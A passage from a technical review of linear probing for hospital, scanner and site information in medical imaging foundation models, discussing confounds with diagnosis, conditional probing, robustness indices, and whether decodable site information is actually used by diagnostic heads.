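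This score would pass all the checks described so far. The hospitals are the same size, and the rule works equally well on new patients. Shuffling the hospital labels breaks their link with the diagnosis, so the AUROC falls to 0.5, just as it would if the probe had detected the scanner. An untrained encoder that doesn't capture the disease would score lower, so researchers could conclude that pretraining had added information about hospitals.

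Probing each diagnosis separately reveals the problem. In this example, all patients with the same diagnosis have the same representation, so within each group the AUROC is 0.5 and balanced accuracy is 50%. Plain accuracy would hide this, because 80% of the diseased patients come from A, and a probe that always guessed A would be 80% accurate on them.

Another option is to shuffle the site labels only among patients with the same diagnosis. This keeps the 80/20 imbalance, so in the example the shuffled labels give an AUROC of about 0.80, roughly the same as the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same method to language models. Its probes predict whether transferring an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transfers succeed more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score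 well by detecting position alone. However, all 50 probes at the layers the researchers focused on scored higher with the real labels than with labels shuffled within each position, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The diagnosis can only take a probe so far. With prevalences p and q at two hospitals, a perfect diagnosis gives an AUROC of

0.5 + (p − q)/2,

and any score above that must draw on something else. For the pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, the limit is 0.665. The near-perfect hospital identification that Zech and colleagues reported is far beyond it.

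Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, trained classifiers on representations from the foundation model SwiFT to distinguish two sites, Peking 1 and KKI, separately for healthy controls and patients. The data were real functional MRI scans, which record changes in blood oxygenation over time, from ADHD-200, a multi-site collection for research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Accuracy was 100% in both groups, so the difference in diagnosis between the sites could not have produced the score.

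### Measuring what the representation adds

Separate probes for each diagnosis leave less data for each fit. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer an alternative that uses all of it. They train one probe on a baseline variable together with the representation, train another on the baseline alone, and subtract the second score from the first. With the diagnosis Y as the baseline, this is

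Perf([Y; z]) − Perf([Y; 0]),

where Perf is the score on held-out data and the zeros fill the place of z. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the usable information about site that z adds to the diagnosis:

I_V(Z→S | Y) = H_V(S|Y) − H_V(S|Y,Z).

In the two-hospital example, uncertainty about the hospital is 1 bit, and it falls to 0.72 bits once the diagnosis is known. The representation contains only the diagnosis, so it adds 0 bits of information about the hospital beyond what the diagnosis provides.

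A more obvious calculation, probing z alone and subtracting the score obtained from the diagnosis alone, can hide site information. Suppose z does not contain the diagnosis but has a faint scanner trace that identifies the right hospital for 75% of recordings, whether or not the patient is ill. The trace alone provides 0.19 bits about the hospital and the diagnosis alone provides 0.28, so subtraction gives −0.09 bits, which suggests that z adds nothing. But adding the trace to the diagnosis reduces the remaining uncertainty about the hospital from 0.72 to 0.60 bits, a gain of 0.12 bits.

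Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. Subtracting the baseline probe's score suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers of RoBERTa. When they instead conditioned on the word vectors from the input layer, the part-of-speech information missing from those vectors persisted into deeper layers.

Conditioning on diagnosis has limits. A linear conditional probe adds a fixed amount to the site score for each diagnosis, so it can miss a site trace that points in opposite directions in patients and healthy people, which separate probes for the two groups would find. A recorded diagnosis also describes a patient only coarsely. If hospital A's pneumonia patients are sicker than B's, severity can identify the hospital even among people with the same diagnosis. And when every patient comes from one site and every control from another, as in the sleep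 study that combined EEGs from London and Montreal, neither group contains two sites to compare.

### Variables that come with the site

A probe that does well within every diagnosis still shows only that the groups of recordings differ in some way. Zare's perfect scores show that the representations contain enough information to tell two datasets apart. They do not isolate an effect of the device, the hospital or the population, because these are confounded and any one of them alone could produce an AUROC of 1.000.

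The processing also differed. The ds004504 recordings had already been through artefact removal, and Zare's pipeline then filtered out 50 Hz mains interference and standardised the signal's scale. The CAUEEG recordings went through a 60 Hz filter and kept their original scale. REVE's score barely changed when Zare removed the differences in mains frequency and scale, so neither difference was necessary to produce that score.

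REVE also separated ds004504 from an American dataset of 50 people with an AUROC of 1.000. This makes it harder to attribute the first result specifically to a difference between Western and Korean patients. But the second pair of datasets also differed in equipment, processing and illnesses, so the second result does not identify the cause any better.

Researchers can adjust for variables they have recorded. Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the encoders' outputs, and the site scores in the deep layers kept at least 95% of their value. Those three variables are therefore unlikely to explain most of the signal, but unrecorded ones, such as how much people moved in the scanner, still could. Differences in scanner model may not explain a site effect either. The Peking site in ADHD-200 supplied three batches of recordings from identical scanners with identical settings,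 yet Tao and colleagues found that the third batch formed the site's most distinct cluster.

Matched recordings give much better evidence. The SCORPION dataset, used in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), has 48 tissue slides, each scanned on five scanners, with ten regions per slide aligned across the scans. Because every scanner has the same patients, tissue and staining, a probe can't use differences in these to identify the scanner. If it succeeds, it must be detecting something about the scanning. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also used repeated scans of the same specimens and found that the representations of existing foundation models still varied with the scanner. All scans of a slide must stay on the same side of the train-test split, and SCORPION's 2,400 region images still come from only 48 slides.

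With brain scans, researchers can separate the effects of equipment from the effects of whom each site recruits by scanning the same people at several sites. Rahbar cites a functional MRI study by Yamashita and colleagues that did this and found that both effects were comparable in size to those of the psychiatric disorders under study. ABIDE has no such repeat scans, so Rahbar's results cannot separate the two.

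Matched pairs also need the right chance level. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) probed language models with pairs of nearly identical tasks. The initial plan counted a pair as a success only if both predictions were right, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. Simulations showed that it could reach 50%. For example, suppose one slide is scanned on scanners 1 and 2. A probe that always gives the two scans different labels, but picks at random which scan gets which label, gets both right half the time. Scoring each scan separately, with 50% as chance, and treating the two scans as linked in the significance test avoids this error.

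### Low scores

A probe may score at chance because the representation contains no usable site information, or because the experiment failed to detect information that is there. Small samples often cause such failures. Suppose a probe's long-run accuracy is 65%, where chance is 50%, but the test set has only 40 independent recordings. The probe must classify at least 26 correctly to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and it will fall short in more than 40% of such experiments. With 200 recordings, it would fail the test less than 1% of the time.

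One of Zare's clinical probes shows how widely chance results can vary. It classified 59 people as having Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, using one average REVE vector per person. Its AUROC was 0.670, but with shuffled diagnoses the scores varied around 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106. The p-value was 0.099, so the result is compatible both with chance and with a useful amount of diagnostic information.

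Researchers may also probe the wrong layer. In Rahbar's brain encoders, a probe explained 36% to 43% of the variation in age from the middle layer but only 2% to 13% from the last, so a researcher who tested only the last layer could conclude that the encoders don't represent age.

Pooling can have a similar effect. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) found that one of its comparison encoders, which had been pretrained using pooled patch vectors, performed better when the probe used those vectors instead of the class token. In Rahbar's functional MRI experiments, an untrained network that processed the correlations between brain regions had a site score of 0.36 after five layers. Another untrained network, which processed each region's signal over time and then averaged over time, scored 0.10. Rahbar attributes the lower score to the averaging, which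 discards the correlations between regions. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

Linear probes can miss site information that remains after a correction. Tao and colleagues applied ComBat, which adjusts the average and spread of each number in the representation so that they match across sites. Before the correction, linear classifiers identified which of nine ADHD-200 sites a recording came from with 89% to 94% accuracy. Afterwards, their accuracy was 25% to 31%. A support vector machine with curved boundaries still reached 64% accuracy on representations from the foundation model BrainLM and 52% on those from SwiFT. ComBat adjusts each number separately, so sites can still differ in how the numbers vary together, and a nonlinear classifier can use those differences.

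For these reasons, Sion argues that a failed probe is informative only in relation to its sensitivity and statistical power. Researchers can measure sensitivity with a positive control, a test on information known to be present. For a site probe, they could slightly blur a random half of the images and train the same kind of probe to identify the blurred ones. Repeating this with weaker and weaker blur would show roughly how faint a trace the probe can detect with that layer, pooling method and sample size. It would not show whether the probe can detect very different traces, such as a marker in one corner. In Sion's experiment, the probe passed its positive controls and then scored 0.521 on the real question (chance was 0.5, p = 0.18). Sion does not take this as evidence that the information was absent from the model, because the result applies only to the probe, layers and tasks tested.

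## How much site information do current models carry, and where does it come from?

Linear probes on current encoders for tissue slides, brain scans and photographs predict the source of the data far better than chance, as they did on the five EEG encoders that Zare tested. Scores are hard to compare across fields because the studies differ in the number of sites and in how similar those sites are. Comparing scores within a study is more informative, either between site and diagnosis or between two encoders on the same data.

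### Tissue slides

Early work in pathology looked for site information in the slides themselves. Using data from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, Howard and colleagues found that deep learning could easily identify the institution that had supplied a slide, even after common colour normalisation and augmentation (random changes to training images that should make a network less sensitive to colour). The site signature biased the measured accuracy of networks that predicted survival, mutations and tumour stage, and it also carried some information about patients' ethnicity. The team therefore proposed a way to divide the data so that no institution supplies slides for both training and validation.

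Foundation models still carry site information, though training them on slides from many laboratories seemed a possible remedy. Kömen and colleagues tested nine of these models, with 11 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on the lung cancer patches from five sources and on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. On CAMELYON16, a linear probe identified the hospital almost every time, compared with half the time for guessing. Its accuracy still exceeded 97% for most encoders after stain normalisation. Probes generally predicted the site more accurately from newer encoders, which had more training data and did better on clinical tasks.

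Site also accounts for much of the variation in these representations. Kömen and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the lung cancer vectors and predicted site with a nearest-neighbour classifier, using only the directions of greatest variation. For the encoders UNI and Phikon, ten directions almost matched the score from the full vector, which has 1,024 numbers in UNI and 768 in Phikon. CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30. Many other directions also carried site information, so deleting a few would not remove it.

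Encoders with a stronger site signal were not more vulnerable to bias, however. Kömen and colleagues trained linear tumour classifiers on frozen CAMELYON16 representations and varied how strongly tumour status correlated with hospital. Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training data. When all the training tumours came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other, and the test set reversed this, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. At intermediate levels of imbalance, newer encoders such as Virchow and UNI did slightly better than older ones such as Ciga, despite their stronger site signal. The test patches came from only four slides, so small differences between encoders are weak evidence.

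The study does not show what produces the signal. Kömen and colleagues chose sources with similar mixes of diagnoses, but disease stage varied somewhat, and they acknowledge that unknown biological differences may contribute. They did not separate the effects of staining, scanning and tissue preparation.

de Jong and colleagues compared the medical centre directly with the biology. They took 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancers and five centres in 20 of the 25 possible combinations. Always naming the most common centre would be right 25% of the time, and the same is true of the most common cancer. The table gives their results for six of the ten foundation models. (The two Virchow models' accuracies use the class token alone.)

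| Encoder | Centre, logistic regression | Cancer type, logistic regression | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 93.2% | 72.7% | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 78.6% | 1.2 |

With every encoder, logistic regression identified the centre more accurately than the cancer. Some patches may show too little to reveal the cancer, which could explain part of the gap.

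### The robustness index

The last column of the table is a measure that de Jong and colleagues introduced. For each patch, they find the k patches with the most similar vectors and count how many share its cancer type and how many share its centre. The robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

R_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

The index i runs over all patches, and j runs over the k nearest neighbours of patch i. The cancer type is y, the centre is c, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The team set k to 50 and measured similarity by the angle between vectors.

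Suppose k is 10 and the patch shows breast cancer from centre A. Its neighbours might be:

- 4 breast cancer patches from centre A
- 1 breast cancer patch from another centre
- 3 patches of other cancers from centre A
- 2 patches of other cancers from other centres

Five neighbours have the same cancer as this patch and seven come from the same centre, so this patch alone would give 5/7, or 0.71. The real index adds up the counts for all patches before dividing.

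Only Virchow2 scored above 1. With every other encoder, a patch's 50 nearest neighbours shared its centre more often than its cancer type. The realistic maximum on this dataset is about 4, although de Jong and colleagues describe the ideal value as infinite. Even if an encoder grouped patches purely by cancer type, about a quarter of each patch's neighbours would come from its own centre by chance. An encoder that grouped patches purely by centre would score about 0.25, and random vectors would score about 1, so the index has to be read together with the accuracy for cancer type.

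A model with a high index can still carry site information. Virchow2 had a much higher index than Virchow, but logistic regression identified the centre slightly more accurately from Virchow2. The index compares how strongly centre and cancer type influence the distances between patches, and a linear probe does not depend on those distances.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses a revised index that runs from 0 to 1. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the definition. It ignores neighbours from the same physical unit as the patch, such as the same slide, and counts only two kinds of neighbour. SO is the number with the same biological class but a different centre, and OS the number with a different class but the same centre. The index is

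RI = Σ SO / Σ (SO + OS).

In the breast cancer example, if all ten neighbours come from other slides, SO is 1 and OS is 3, so RI is 0.25. For the same set of neighbours, RI is above 0.5 exactly when the older ratio is above 1. The older ratio also counts neighbours that share both cancer and centre. These add equally to its numerator and denominator, which pulls it towards 1.

PathoROB covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres in three datasets, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its developers, led by Kömen, tested 20 foundation models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). This is compatible with the earlier finding that newer encoders have higher site scores, because more training can make both tissue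 type and site easier to decode while increasing the influence of tissue type on distances.

In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised the mean index of every encoder by 0.048 to 0.366, and the values converged towards roughly 0.9.

de Jong and colleagues also looked at the patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned to the wrong cancer. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the encoder ignored the centre, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours did so in more than 95% of cases. The team concludes that such a classifier effectively sorts patches by centre, although the analysis covers only its errors.

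The evidence that the centre influences logistic regression is weaker. Patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong for centre-related reasons were also more often wrong under logistic regression, and the team takes this as a sign that the centre influences both classifiers. Patches that are hard to classify for other reasons could produce the same pattern. The team also asks whether high accuracy on cancer type depends on centre features, because encoders that predict cancer type well tend to predict the centre well too, but a more detailed representation could equally improve both.

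### Brain scans

Souza, Winder and colleagues, in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, probed a network trained to detect Parkinson's disease from structural MRI scans. Their 1,880 scans came from 41 centres and 19 types of scanner, and 867 were of people with the disease. The network distinguished patients from healthy people with 74% accuracy on 402 test scans. The team then trained linear probes on the input to the network's last layer.

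The probes identified the centre with 71% accuracy and the scanner type with 79%, compared with 2.4% and 5.3% for random guessing. The centres differed in size, though, and the probe could identify only about 20 of the 41, so its correct predictions came mostly from centres with many scans. A probe for sex reached 75%, but always predicting "male" would have been right for 65% of the test scans. Its balanced accuracy was 68.5%, the average of 92% for men and 45% for women. All these scores may be slightly too high, since the team used the test set to decide when to stop training.

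Souza and colleagues infer that the disease network may use site as a shortcut. They support this with a mediation analysis, which splits the association between true and predicted diagnosis into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable, here the centre that the probe predicted. The indirect effect (1.499) was about as large as the direct effect (1.490). For scanner type, the indirect effect was smaller (0.728, compared with a direct effect of 2.003).

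These figures don't establish that the network relied on site. Some centres supplied mostly patients, and at least one supplied only healthy people. The site probe and the disease head read the same representation, so brain features typical of Parkinson's could raise the disease score and lead the probe to predict a centre with many patients. That would produce an indirect effect even if the disease head used no scanner information. The study also has no untrained network for comparison, so the site information may not have come from learning about Parkinson's.

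Tao and colleagues studied encoders that were never trained on a diagnosis. BrainLM learns by filling in hidden parts of the activity signals from 424 brain regions. SwiFT takes the whole scan and learns by contrastive training, which brings the representations of matching recordings closer together and pushes others apart. The team compressed each representation to 20 numbers with principal component analysis and tried two linear classifiers and one nonlinear one. The table gives the range of the classifiers' accuracies on three collections of functional MRI scans: ADHD-200, ABIDE I and FBIRN (for schizophrenia research).

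| Data and encoder | Sites | Always naming the largest site | Site accuracy | Always naming the commoner diagnosis | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN, BrainLM | 7 | 19% | 51–57% | 51% | 48–57% |
| FBIRN, SwiFT | 7 | 19% | 44–49% | 51% | 65–70% |
| ADHD-200, BrainLM | 9 | 28% | 90–94% | 64% | 65–68% |
| ADHD-200, SwiFT | 9 | 28% | 85–89% | 64% | 68–71% |
| ABIDE I, BrainLM | 17 | 17% | 61–84% | 52% | 51–53% |
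| ABIDE I, SwiFT | 17 | 17% | 84–89% | 52% | 48–49% |

BrainLM's and SwiFT's diagnosis scores on ADHD-200 are close to what a rule based only on site would achieve. Always answering "healthy" would be right for 64% of the participants. Choosing the more common diagnosis at each site would be right for 67%, partly because two sites supplied no patients. BrainLM's scores are around 67%, and SwiFT's are at most four points higher, which is within the margin of error of about six points for a test set of about 228 scans.

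The team compressed the representations to 20 numbers before classification, so the high site scores show that site is among the largest sources of variation. This compression would discard diagnostic information in directions with less variation, so the representations may contain such information despite the low diagnosis scores.

Site scores were lowest in FBIRN, whose organisers had standardised the scanning protocol to reduce differences between sites. This is consistent with equipment and settings affecting the scores, although the three collections differ in many other ways. The FBIRN site that stood out most was the only one that used a particular General Electric scanner and collected data in a spiral pattern.

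Tao and colleagues also compared the encoders with a traditional, hand-designed summary of the same scans, the correlations between activity in different brain regions. They used a statistic called pseudo-F, which is larger when groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. For site in ADHD-200, pseudo-F was 30 for the correlations, 132 for SwiFT and 524 for BrainLM, and the order was the same in the other two collections. The team concludes that the encoders amplify site signatures. But a correlation doesn't change when a scanner scales a whole signal up or down, so the correlations may have discarded site information that the encoders merely kept.

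When the team deliberately tied site to diagnosis, a classifier on SwiFT's representations could separate the two groups without any diagnostic information. It distinguished healthy people at Peking 1 from patients at KKI with 100% accuracy. Within the individual sites, diagnostic accuracy was 77% and 72%, about the same as labeling everyone healthy.

### Photographs

With photographs, researchers can assign the nuisance variable themselves. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave each ImageNet photograph a randomly chosen processing setting, such as a level of JPEG compression, and trained a linear probe to predict the setting from a frozen encoder. A random setting is unrelated to the photograph's subject, so this probe avoids the confounding that affects comparisons between hospitals. For camera settings such as aperture, the team had to rely on Flickr photographs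 with recorded metadata. The probes beat chance on both kinds of variable, and did so more clearly for encoders trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of the dataset, than for those trained on ImageNet-1k.

Ramos and colleagues showed earlier that processing and camera type also affect which images an encoder treats as similar. They measured this with a nearest-neighbour classifier that identifies the object in a photograph. In one test, the examples of the correct object had the same processing as the test photograph, and all other examples had different processing. A second test reversed this. An encoder unaffected by processing would give the same accuracy in both tests.

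Stojnić and colleagues report such differences for a network trained only on AI-generated images, all with the same high-quality compression. Its accuracy differed by 2.0 percentage points for JPEG compression and 6.1 points for resizing, similar to the differences for a network trained on real photographs. They suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training photographs. If so, controlling the final file format is not enough to remove these traces.

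### Why ordinary training leaves site information in place

Site information can survive training simply because keeping it costs nothing. Take a head that predicts the probability of disease as p = σ(w·z + b), where σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for disease and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the representation is

∂L/∂z = (p − y)w.

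When a linear output layer with weight vector w makes a prediction from a representation z, the gradient of the loss with respect to z always lies along w. Moving z at right angles to w changes neither the prediction nor the loss. If z has 1,024 numbers, 1,023 independent directions are at right angles to w. Scanner information in any of them doesn't affect the loss, so the loss puts no direct pressure on the encoder to remove it.

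Training can remove some information that a task doesn't need, even though the task loss doesn't directly require its removal. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on synthetic images in which they controlled which features were relevant to the task. Training strengthened the relevant features and partially suppressed the irrelevant ones.

The layers of a network show the same partial suppression. Stojnić and colleagues probed the five blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, and the probe's accuracy on JPEG settings rose up to the third block and then fell. In medical images, the explanation is still an inference, but two results make it plausible. Sex was somewhat decodable from the Parkinson's network, although it had no significant association with the disease in those data. Rahbar could also decode site from untrained encoders,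 so site information can be present in a trained network simply because training did not remove it.

### Reconstruction and matching

Other training objectives can favour site information. In reconstruction, a network sees part of a recording and learns to predict the rest, usually by minimising the average squared error. Suppose one scanner makes every point in an image one unit brighter than average and another, equally common, makes every point one unit darker. If the representation doesn't encode which scanner was used, the best guess is the average brightness, which adds a squared error of 1 at every hidden point. A single bit identifying the scanner removes that error. A small lesion affects only a few points, so representing it reduces the total error much less. The objective doesn't favour random noise, because the visible part of the recording can't predict it.

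No study discussed here has isolated this effect. BrainLM learns by reconstruction, and its pseudo-F values for site were higher than SwiFT's in all three collections, as the explanation predicts. But the two encoders also differ in architecture and input, and on ABIDE I the linear classifiers identified site more accurately from SwiFT than from BrainLM.

Contrastive training can reward site information in another way. A common version takes two altered views of the same image, such as two crops, and trains the encoder to pick out the second view from a set of candidates. For a view with representation z and its true partner z⁺, the loss is

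L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/τ) ],

where sim measures similarity, the sum runs over all the candidates including the true partner, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. Suppose there are 100 candidates, 20 from each of five hospitals. Without any information, the chance of picking the right one is 1 in 100, which corresponds to a loss of 6.6 bits. Both views carry the same scanner and staining traces, so an encoder that detects only the hospital can rule out 80 candidates and reduce the loss to 4.3 bits.

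The advantage disappears if all the candidates come from one hospital. It also shrinks if training changes the colour and sharpness of each view separately. Stojnić and colleagues found that combining colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey greatly reduced a network's sensitivity to both processing and camera. But they tested this on a network that learned from object labels, so the result doesn't show what happens in contrastive training.

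Self-supervised encoders in the DINO family, which learn without labels by matching views of an image, were less sensitive to processing and camera than encoders trained with labels or captions, but they still showed some sensitivity. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to the usefulness of processing and camera traces for matching views of the same image, which is also an inference. de Jong and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument for pathology, that self-supervised methods are designed to capture any difference between images and that centres do produce real differences. The gains from contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias show that contrastive training need not favour site information; much depends on which images the training treats as matching.

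### When site helps to predict the label

If site and diagnosis are correlated, site information lowers the training loss directly. In the invented example with hospitals A and B, 30% of A's images and 2% of B's show the disease. If each hospital supplies the same number of images, a model that always predicts the overall rate of 16% has a cross-entropy of 0.63 bits. A model that uses only the hospital, and predicts 30% or 2%, lowers this to 0.51 bits. The gain is smaller for a model that can already detect the disease, and it is zero if the hospital adds no information about the diagnosis beyond what the lungs show.

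Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, proves a consequence of this for a simple model. The label is

y = w_s·s + ρ(w_n·n) + ε,

where s is the real signal, n the nuisance, ε random noise, and ρ the strength of the nuisance's link to the label. A predictor that ignores n has a mean squared error at least ρ² above the best possible, so the best predictor must respond to n. If the head can magnify changes in z by at most a factor of L, the encoder must let z change by at least about ρ/L, on average, for each unit of change in n along w_n. The proof covers only this linear model with normally distributed variables. It also requires n to carry information about y beyond what s provides. Rajput treats chest X-rays with scanner artefacts as a motivating example and does not claim to have shown that they meet this condition.

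For photographs, Stojnić and colleagues tested the effect of correlation between JPEG settings and object classes. They randomly assigned one of 22 settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then made versions of the training set in which a chosen share of the images was recompressed with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. The setting gives no information about the class when that share is 0%, and it narrows the 1,000 classes to about 45 when the share is 100%.

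When JPEG settings had 0% correlation with the classes, a probe on the trained ResNet-50 predicted the setting at close to chance. Its accuracy rose as the correlation grew stronger. Resizing, camera make and aperture also became easier to predict, although the team had correlated only JPEG settings with the classes. When the correlation was strong, the probe's accuracy no longer fell in the deeper blocks. The network also became worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs, but better when the test photographs followed the same JPEG pattern as its training set.

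The network trained at 0% had less JPEG information than one trained on unaltered ImageNet, and Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to the weak natural correlations in ImageNet. But recompression also exposed the first network to many JPEG settings within every class, which could itself have taught it to ignore them. The comparisons between different levels of correlation are stronger evidence because every version used the same 22 settings.

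A second experiment used photographs and captions from the web, where camera settings naturally correlate with topic. Pictures of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Three training sets of 6.4 million images had weak, ordinary or strong correlations between camera settings and topic. Stronger correlations made camera differences interfere more with finding images of the same subject. Probe scores for camera settings showed no clear pattern, so stronger correlations did not simply make more camera information decodable.

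The evidence for hospitals is less direct. Zech and colleagues varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia but did not probe the resulting representations. *Biased data, biased AI* measured the representations of two networks with the same structure and found higher site accuracy for the one trained on cancer. A correlation between cancer labels and institution could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the other network had not been trained on tissue slides.

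In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments on synthetic images, when either of two features alone was enough to predict the label, networks mainly represented the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. In some cases an easy but weakly predictive feature suppressed a harder feature that predicted the label better. Rahbar found that site was much easier to decode than diagnosis from pretrained brain encoders, and that site was about as decodable from untrained encoders as from pretrained ones. If the result from synthetic images carries over to scans, a network trained on data where site and diagnosis coincide would tend to represent site at the expense of the disease.

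## Does a decodable site mean that the model uses it?

A high site score does not show that a model uses the site, because a probe does not test the part of the network that makes the prediction. Suppose a representation has only two entries, d and s. Entry d is +1 if the patient has the disease and −1 otherwise, and s is +1 at one hospital and −1 at another. In the training data, d and s agree in 90% of cases. Head A predicts disease exactly when d is +1, and Head B predicts it exactly when s is +1.

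| | Site probe | Accuracy when d and s agree in 90% of cases | In 50% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Head B | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The site probe scores 100% in both rows because both heads receive the same representation. But head B does no better than guessing when the correlation disappears, and is nearly always wrong when it reverses.

In this example, ordinary test accuracy would distinguish the two heads, but it would not if the disease entry were less reliable. Suppose d and s each match the true diagnosis in only 90% of patients. Both heads are then right 90% of the time on new patients from the training hospitals, and their probe scores are still the same. Distinguishing them requires data in which the link between hospital and disease differs from the one in the training data.

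A head can also depend on site to a limited degree. Suppose head C computes the score 2d + s and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ. The score always has the same sign as d, so a yes-or-no answer never depends on the hospital. But a patient with the disease gets a probability of 95% at one hospital and 73% at the other. If doctors treat only patients with a probability above 80%, they will treat this patient at the first hospital but not at the second.

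### A proof for any encoder

The two-head example keeps the representation fixed and changes what the head does with it. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, does the reverse, keeping the predictions fixed and changing the representation. Take any encoder f and any head c, so that the prediction for an image x is c(f(x)). Append some further information q(x) to the representation, and let the new head ignore it:

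f′(x) = (f(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u).

Then, for every image,

c′(f′(x)) = c(f(x)).

The two networks make identical predictions on every test set, including one from a new hospital. But if q(x) is the hospital, a site probe on the new representation will be perfect, regardless of its accuracy on the old one.

Sevetlidis derives a general criterion from this. A network's predictions reveal a property of its representation only if every permitted combination of encoder and head that makes those predictions shares the property. Whether site information can go unused therefore depends on which heads are permitted. A linear disease head allows it, because infinitely many representations give the same score. It would be impossible if every permitted head gave a different output for each different representation, because any change in the representation would then change the prediction.

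To demonstrate the construction, Sevetlidis trained a network to detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with 93.0% accuracy. Sevetlidis then appended the label for another attribute, such as eyeglasses, to the 512-number representation, testing each of 39 attributes separately. The smile predictions did not change for any of the 19,962 test images, but the AUROC of a linear probe for the appended attribute rose to 1.000 every time. The gain averaged 0.137 and was largest for big lips, which started at 0.680, and smallest for baldness, which started at 0.977. Appending a random number or shuffled attribute labels made practically no difference.

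A second demonstration, closer to the problem of recording sites, uses PACS and OfficeHome, two image collections that each cover four domains, such as photographs and drawings. The task is to recognise the object. A probe initially identified the domain with 94.9% accuracy in PACS and 66.7% in OfficeHome. Appending the domain label raised both figures to 100%, while object recognition accuracy stayed at 92.2% and 75.6%.

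The appended labels came from the datasets' annotations, not from the images, and Sevetlidis acknowledges that the proof therefore applies to a network that receives those annotations as an extra input. This hardly matters for recording sites, because Zech and colleagues' network identifies the hospital almost perfectly from the X-ray, so its output could serve as q(x).

A more serious limitation is that nobody builds diagnostic networks this way. The proof shows that unused site information is possible, but not that it is common in networks that learned their own representations. The smile network offers a hint. Before Sevetlidis appended anything, linear probes already identified hats, eyeglasses and sex with AUROCs of 0.975, 0.973 and 0.949, but these scores don't show whether the smile head used any of that information.

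Sevetlidis also used five methods to train networks and compared the networks' probe scores with their errors. The images came from Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the nuisance variable is the background, water or land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst, and it falls when the network relies on the background. All five methods had similar overall accuracy, between 87.7% and 89.0%.

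| Training method | Background probe (balanced accuracy) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.7% | 59.0% |
| Narrow bottleneck in the representation | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| Variational information bottleneck | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| Penalty for changing when the image is altered | 89.3% | 63.1% |
| Supervised contrastive training | 89.3% | 60.0% |

The two methods that made the background harder to decode did not improve worst-group accuracy, and the method with the highest average worst-group accuracy had one of the highest probe scores. Worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points across each method's ten runs, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. But there is no sign in it that methods with lower probe scores relied less on the background.

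### Race in chest X-rays

The best-known medical dispute over this inference concerns patients' race, but the same reasoning applies to hospital site. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, although radiologists generally believe the task to be impossible. Obvious proxies for race did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.55 for body-mass index alone and at most 0.61 for the diagnostic labels.

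Those networks were trained to predict race, so their scores show only that the images contain information about race. Gichoya and colleagues also tested a network trained to detect disease by freezing it and probing it for race, according to a 2023 chest X-ray study by Glocker and colleagues. The probe worked even when race and disease were poorly correlated, and Gichoya and colleagues concluded that diagnostic models were at risk of using race in their decisions.

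Glocker and colleagues call this procedure the "supervised prediction layer information test", or SPLIT. They argue that its result depends on how the two tasks are related, and they distinguish three possibilities. Their illustration uses colours and shapes, but two features, x₁ and x₂, and the familiar tasks of predicting disease and site will do as well:

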